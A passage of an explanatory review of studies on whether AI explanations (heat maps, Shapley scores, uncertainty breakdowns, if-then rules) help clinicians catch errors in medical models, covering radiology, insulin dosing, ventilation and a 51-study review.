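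Mistakes in the reasoning didn't put the radiologists off either. With step-by-step text they followed 94.0% of correct diagnoses that came with a wrong explanation, against 90.8% when the explanation was right. That is harmless when the diagnosis is right, but it suggests that few readers treated a faulty step as a warning. (These rates come from very few cases. GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning was wrong on only four of the 20, and a radiologist may have reached the same diagnosis independently.)

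GPT-4 alone did better than the average radiologist in any of the four groups, so on these cases the average radiologist would have scored higher by copying its answers. When a model is stronger than its users, they will score higher in a trial that measures only accuracy if they defer to the model. This will happen more often as models improve.

### Explanations adjusted until doctors agreed

An insulin model in Shanghai raises the question of what happens when researchers deliberately make explanations plausible. The model recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, its developers, He, Ying and colleagues (2026), explained each dose with an extension of Shapley values that scores pairs of inputs as well as single ones. Software computes the scores by replacing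 some of the inputs, running the model and fitting a simple formula to the results, so the scores come from the model's behaviour and not from its activations.

Doctors found many of the first explanations unreasonable. In one case, a patient's insulin before lunch had been cut from 6 units to 3, and their blood sugar after lunch had then risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. A doctor would take this as a reason to raise the dose, but the explanation gave the combination a negative score, meaning it lowered the dose.

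The researchers didn't change the dosing model in response. They changed how they calculated the explanation, by adding penalties for breaking medical rules:

quantity to minimise = mismatch with the model's outputs + λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₖVₖ

Each V measures how badly the scores break one rule, and each λ sets the weight given to that violation. The rules covered changes in blood sugar, other diabetes drugs and missing records, among other things. Three specialists repeatedly reviewed the explanations, and engineers adjusted the rules after each review until the specialists were satisfied. In the lunch example, the score became positive.

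The explanations improved by the doctors' standards. Across 40 cases, the share of the experts' most important factors that appeared in the explanation's top ten rose from 58.6% to 80.6%. The share of items that experts judged right in every respect (the factor, its direction and its size) rose from 52.5% to 74.3%. The paper calls this "correctness", but it measures plausibility, because the experts compared the explanation with medical knowledge and not with the model.

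Whether the new explanations are more faithful depends on why the old ones looked wrong. The software only estimates the Shapley scores, and medical rules could correct some of the errors. But the original score may have been right. Suppose the model really does lower the dose by 2 units when the pattern in the lunch example appears, which would be a dangerous fault. An unrestricted fit would give the pattern a score of about −2. A fit with a heavy penalty on negative scores would have to give it a score of zero or above, and either attribute the missing 2 units to something else or leave them unexplained. The doctor would then see reasons that looked medically sensible for a dose that was too low.

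An engineer could settle this for the lunch example by changing only those values and running the model again. He and colleagues report no such test. They scrambled one input at a time to see how much worse the predictions became, and found that previous insulin doses were important, as their explanations had also indicated. That test shows how much an input matters but not the direction of its effect, which is what the penalty had changed.

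Eight clinicians then set doses for 40 cases three times, with at least a week between rounds. The researchers compared their doses with those of a panel of three specialists:

| Support | Average error in dose | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 units | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 units | 7.79 |
| Recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 units | 8.49 |

The full system significantly reduced the error compared with no support. Adding an explanation to the recommended dose raised confidence but did not significantly reduce the error. Accuracy improved mainly among the four junior clinicians. All the clinicians went through the rounds in the same order, so they also had more practice by the last round.

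In a small additional experiment, the researchers secretly shuffled the explanations in ten cases, attaching scores to the wrong factors, and had experts confirm that the results made no medical sense. They measured benefit with a single score that combined dose accuracy and confidence. With the shuffled explanations, the benefit shrank and in some instances turned into harm, most of all for the junior clinicians.

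So the clinicians were reading the explanations, not just feeling reassured that there was one. The result is otherwise hard to interpret because the score doesn't separate lost confidence from worse dosing. Losing confidence over a nonsensical explanation is healthy, but setting a worse dose because of it is not, especially if the recommended dose was sound.

These clinicians reacted to wrong explanations, while the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' trial hardly did. A likely reason is that GPT-4's wrong explanations were well-written medical arguments, while the shuffled ones were absurd by design. If so, doctors notice implausible explanations, whether or not they are faithful. This is a serious problem for the penalty method, which removes odd explanations, because an odd explanation is a doctor's best chance of spotting a medical fault in the model. The method may even be most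 harmful when careful doctors use the model, because they would have noticed the negative score and asked about it.

The experiment that would test this is missing. Researchers would show clinicians a wrong dose recommendation from a model, once with the original explanation and once with the medically corrected one, and count how often they rejected the dose with each.

### Explaining doubt, and rejecting simple rules

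An explanation can also describe where a model's uncertainty comes from. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, compress a patient's data with the first part of the prediction model and train a decoder to rebuild the data from the result. If a value comes back badly wrong, the patient is probably unlike those the model learned from. They multiply the error for each input by that input's importance for the prediction:

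uncertainty from input j = |xⱼ − x̂ⱼ| × ωⱼ

Here xⱼ is the original value, x̂ⱼ the rebuilt one and ωⱼ the input's share of the total attribution. The method therefore uses the model's internals. In one example, a model wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man who drank and smoked but was otherwise healthy. The total uncertainty was 0.916, and 0.48 of it came from the entry "smoker: yes". An oncologist said that a yes or no was not enough, and that one would need to know how much the man smoked.

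This reaction seems more useful than trust or distrust, because the oncologist now knows what to ask the patient. Wang and colleagues report that, in a user study, these explanations raised medical experts' confidence in correct predictions and lowered it in wrong ones, compared with an uncertainty score alone. This is the desired pattern, but lower confidence does not always change decisions. Geneticists in Sümer and colleagues' study became less confident when shown wrong predictions but still accepted them.

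Some doctors would rather have no explanation than a misleading one. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026) showed four intensive-care physicians mock-ups of a system that recommends ventilator settings. One design explained each recommendation with a simple if-then rule that approximated the model. The mock-ups had no working model behind them, so the physicians were judging the idea.

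Three of the four found the rule easy to understand and well presented, and the fourth gave no answer. All four considered it unsuitable for clinical work. Two wrote that it would give "false security", and a third wrote much the same. They worried that less experienced colleagues would think they understood the model, or would learn unvalidated rules from it. They felt that a note saying the rules were only approximate would take up more of the reader's attention. All four had worked on the project before and probably knew more about such systems than most of their colleagues, so a doctor new to the system might have been content with the rule.

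### Fifty-one studies of medical images

Read quickly, the review by Ud Din and colleagues is encouraging. They counted only studies that had measured an outcome explicitly:

| Outcome | Studies | Positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 |
| Safety, including over-reliance | 6 | 2 |

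The third row probably overstates how much explanations help, because it counts studies in which doctors did better with an explained model than with no model. Most of that gain may come from the model's answer. The row includes Jin and colleagues' study of neurosurgeons as a positive result, although adding the heat map made no significant difference.

The last row is closest to the question of catching errors, and only six studies looked at it explicitly. Two found that explanations helped, two that they made things worse, one that they had no effect, and one that they raised confidence in right and wrong predictions alike. In one of the two studies where explanations made things worse, by Bergomi and colleagues, ten clinicians followed the model on 86% of the cases where its prediction was deliberately wrong. In the other, by Rezaeian and colleagues, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer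 less accurately as the explanations became more detailed.

Most of the evidence is weak. The reviewers rated only eight of the studies as having a low risk of bias, and 33 studies had ten clinicians or fewer. Twenty-one used questionnaires or a specialist's opinion of the output and never measured whether explanations changed what doctors did. In one of the better studies, the 27 ophthalmologists often thought they understood an explanation when they didn't, so questionnaire answers may be unreliable.

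Only four of the 51 studies took place in clinical practice or close to it. In one, by Carlile and colleagues, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and heat maps for chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic and did not change their diagnoses. In another, by Liu and colleagues, diagnosis improved at three hospitals. None of the 51 measured whether patients fared better, or whether doctors learned over time when to distrust a model.

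Ud Din and colleagues consider explanations based on examples or medical concepts more promising than heat maps. Their case for example-based explanations relies heavily on the comparison of counterfactual images with heat maps, in which the participants were mostly lay people. In the largest study of concept-based explanations, 46 clinicians at six hospitals rated explanations of ultrasound scans. About three quarters of the ratings were favourable, but such ratings don't measure whether the explanations helped clinicians catch model errors.

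### Cheaper checking or easier deference

The argument for explanations is that they can make an answer easier to check. A radiologist who reads that an estimate depends on the chest drain can glance at the film to see whether there is a drain and whether to be suspicious of this patient's estimate. Without the explanation, the radiologist would have to read the whole film to check the estimate. On this view, heat maps disappoint because they save no work. The radiologist still has to judge the marked area, and a competent one would have looked there anyway.

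The argument against these explanations is that they give busy experts a reason to stop checking. Many of the statements in an explanation of a wrong answer can be true. For example, a model may wrongly call a harmless mole cancerous and cite grey patterns that the mole really has. A dermatologist who confirms the patterns can easily mistake that for checking the diagnosis.

Eye tracking gives a little evidence about how much effort checking takes. In the 2025 melanoma trial by Chanda and colleagues, dermatologists fixed their gaze on more points when explanations were on the screen, 16.7 instead of 14.2 when they agreed with the system and 22.7 instead of 19.6 when they disagreed. The explanations seem to have added to the reading without replacing any of it, though a longer look may also be more careful. Nagendran and colleagues, cited in the review, found that physicians gave explanations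 no more attention when the advice was unsafe.

The evidence so far doesn't settle which argument is right. No trial that distinguishes right from wrong advice clearly shows that heat maps, professional terms or step-by-step text lead doctors to reject more wrong answers. But the increases in over-reliance are also mostly small or uncertain. The most consistent effect of explanations is to raise doctors' confidence, which may make them less inclined to ask for a second opinion.

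The remedies with some evidence behind them make the reader do more work. Cabitza and colleagues tested a "judicial" format, which presents the evidence for and against a diagnosis. With ten clinicians, it improved both accuracy and how well their trust matched the model's reliability. In another experiment, with 16 clinicians, they replaced marks on the image with similar past cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Both studies are small. Similar cases may work because they help the doctor judge the patient, but they don't show how the model reached its answer.

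The judicial format could use findings from inside a model. For the invented X-ray, the screen might display a note that the edge of a collapsed lung seems visible, next to how far the estimate falls when the engineer turns off the drain signal. The radiologist would then have to look at the lung edge before accepting the estimate.

A finding like this may not belong on individual films, because reliance on drains is a fault of the whole model and a radiologist needs to learn about it only once. A trial could warn only half of the radiologists beforehand that low estimates are unreliable for patients without a drain, then count how many untreated collapses each group misses. It should also count false alarms, because a warning that makes radiologists distrust every low estimate would help them catch more errors but also lead to many unnecessary examinations.
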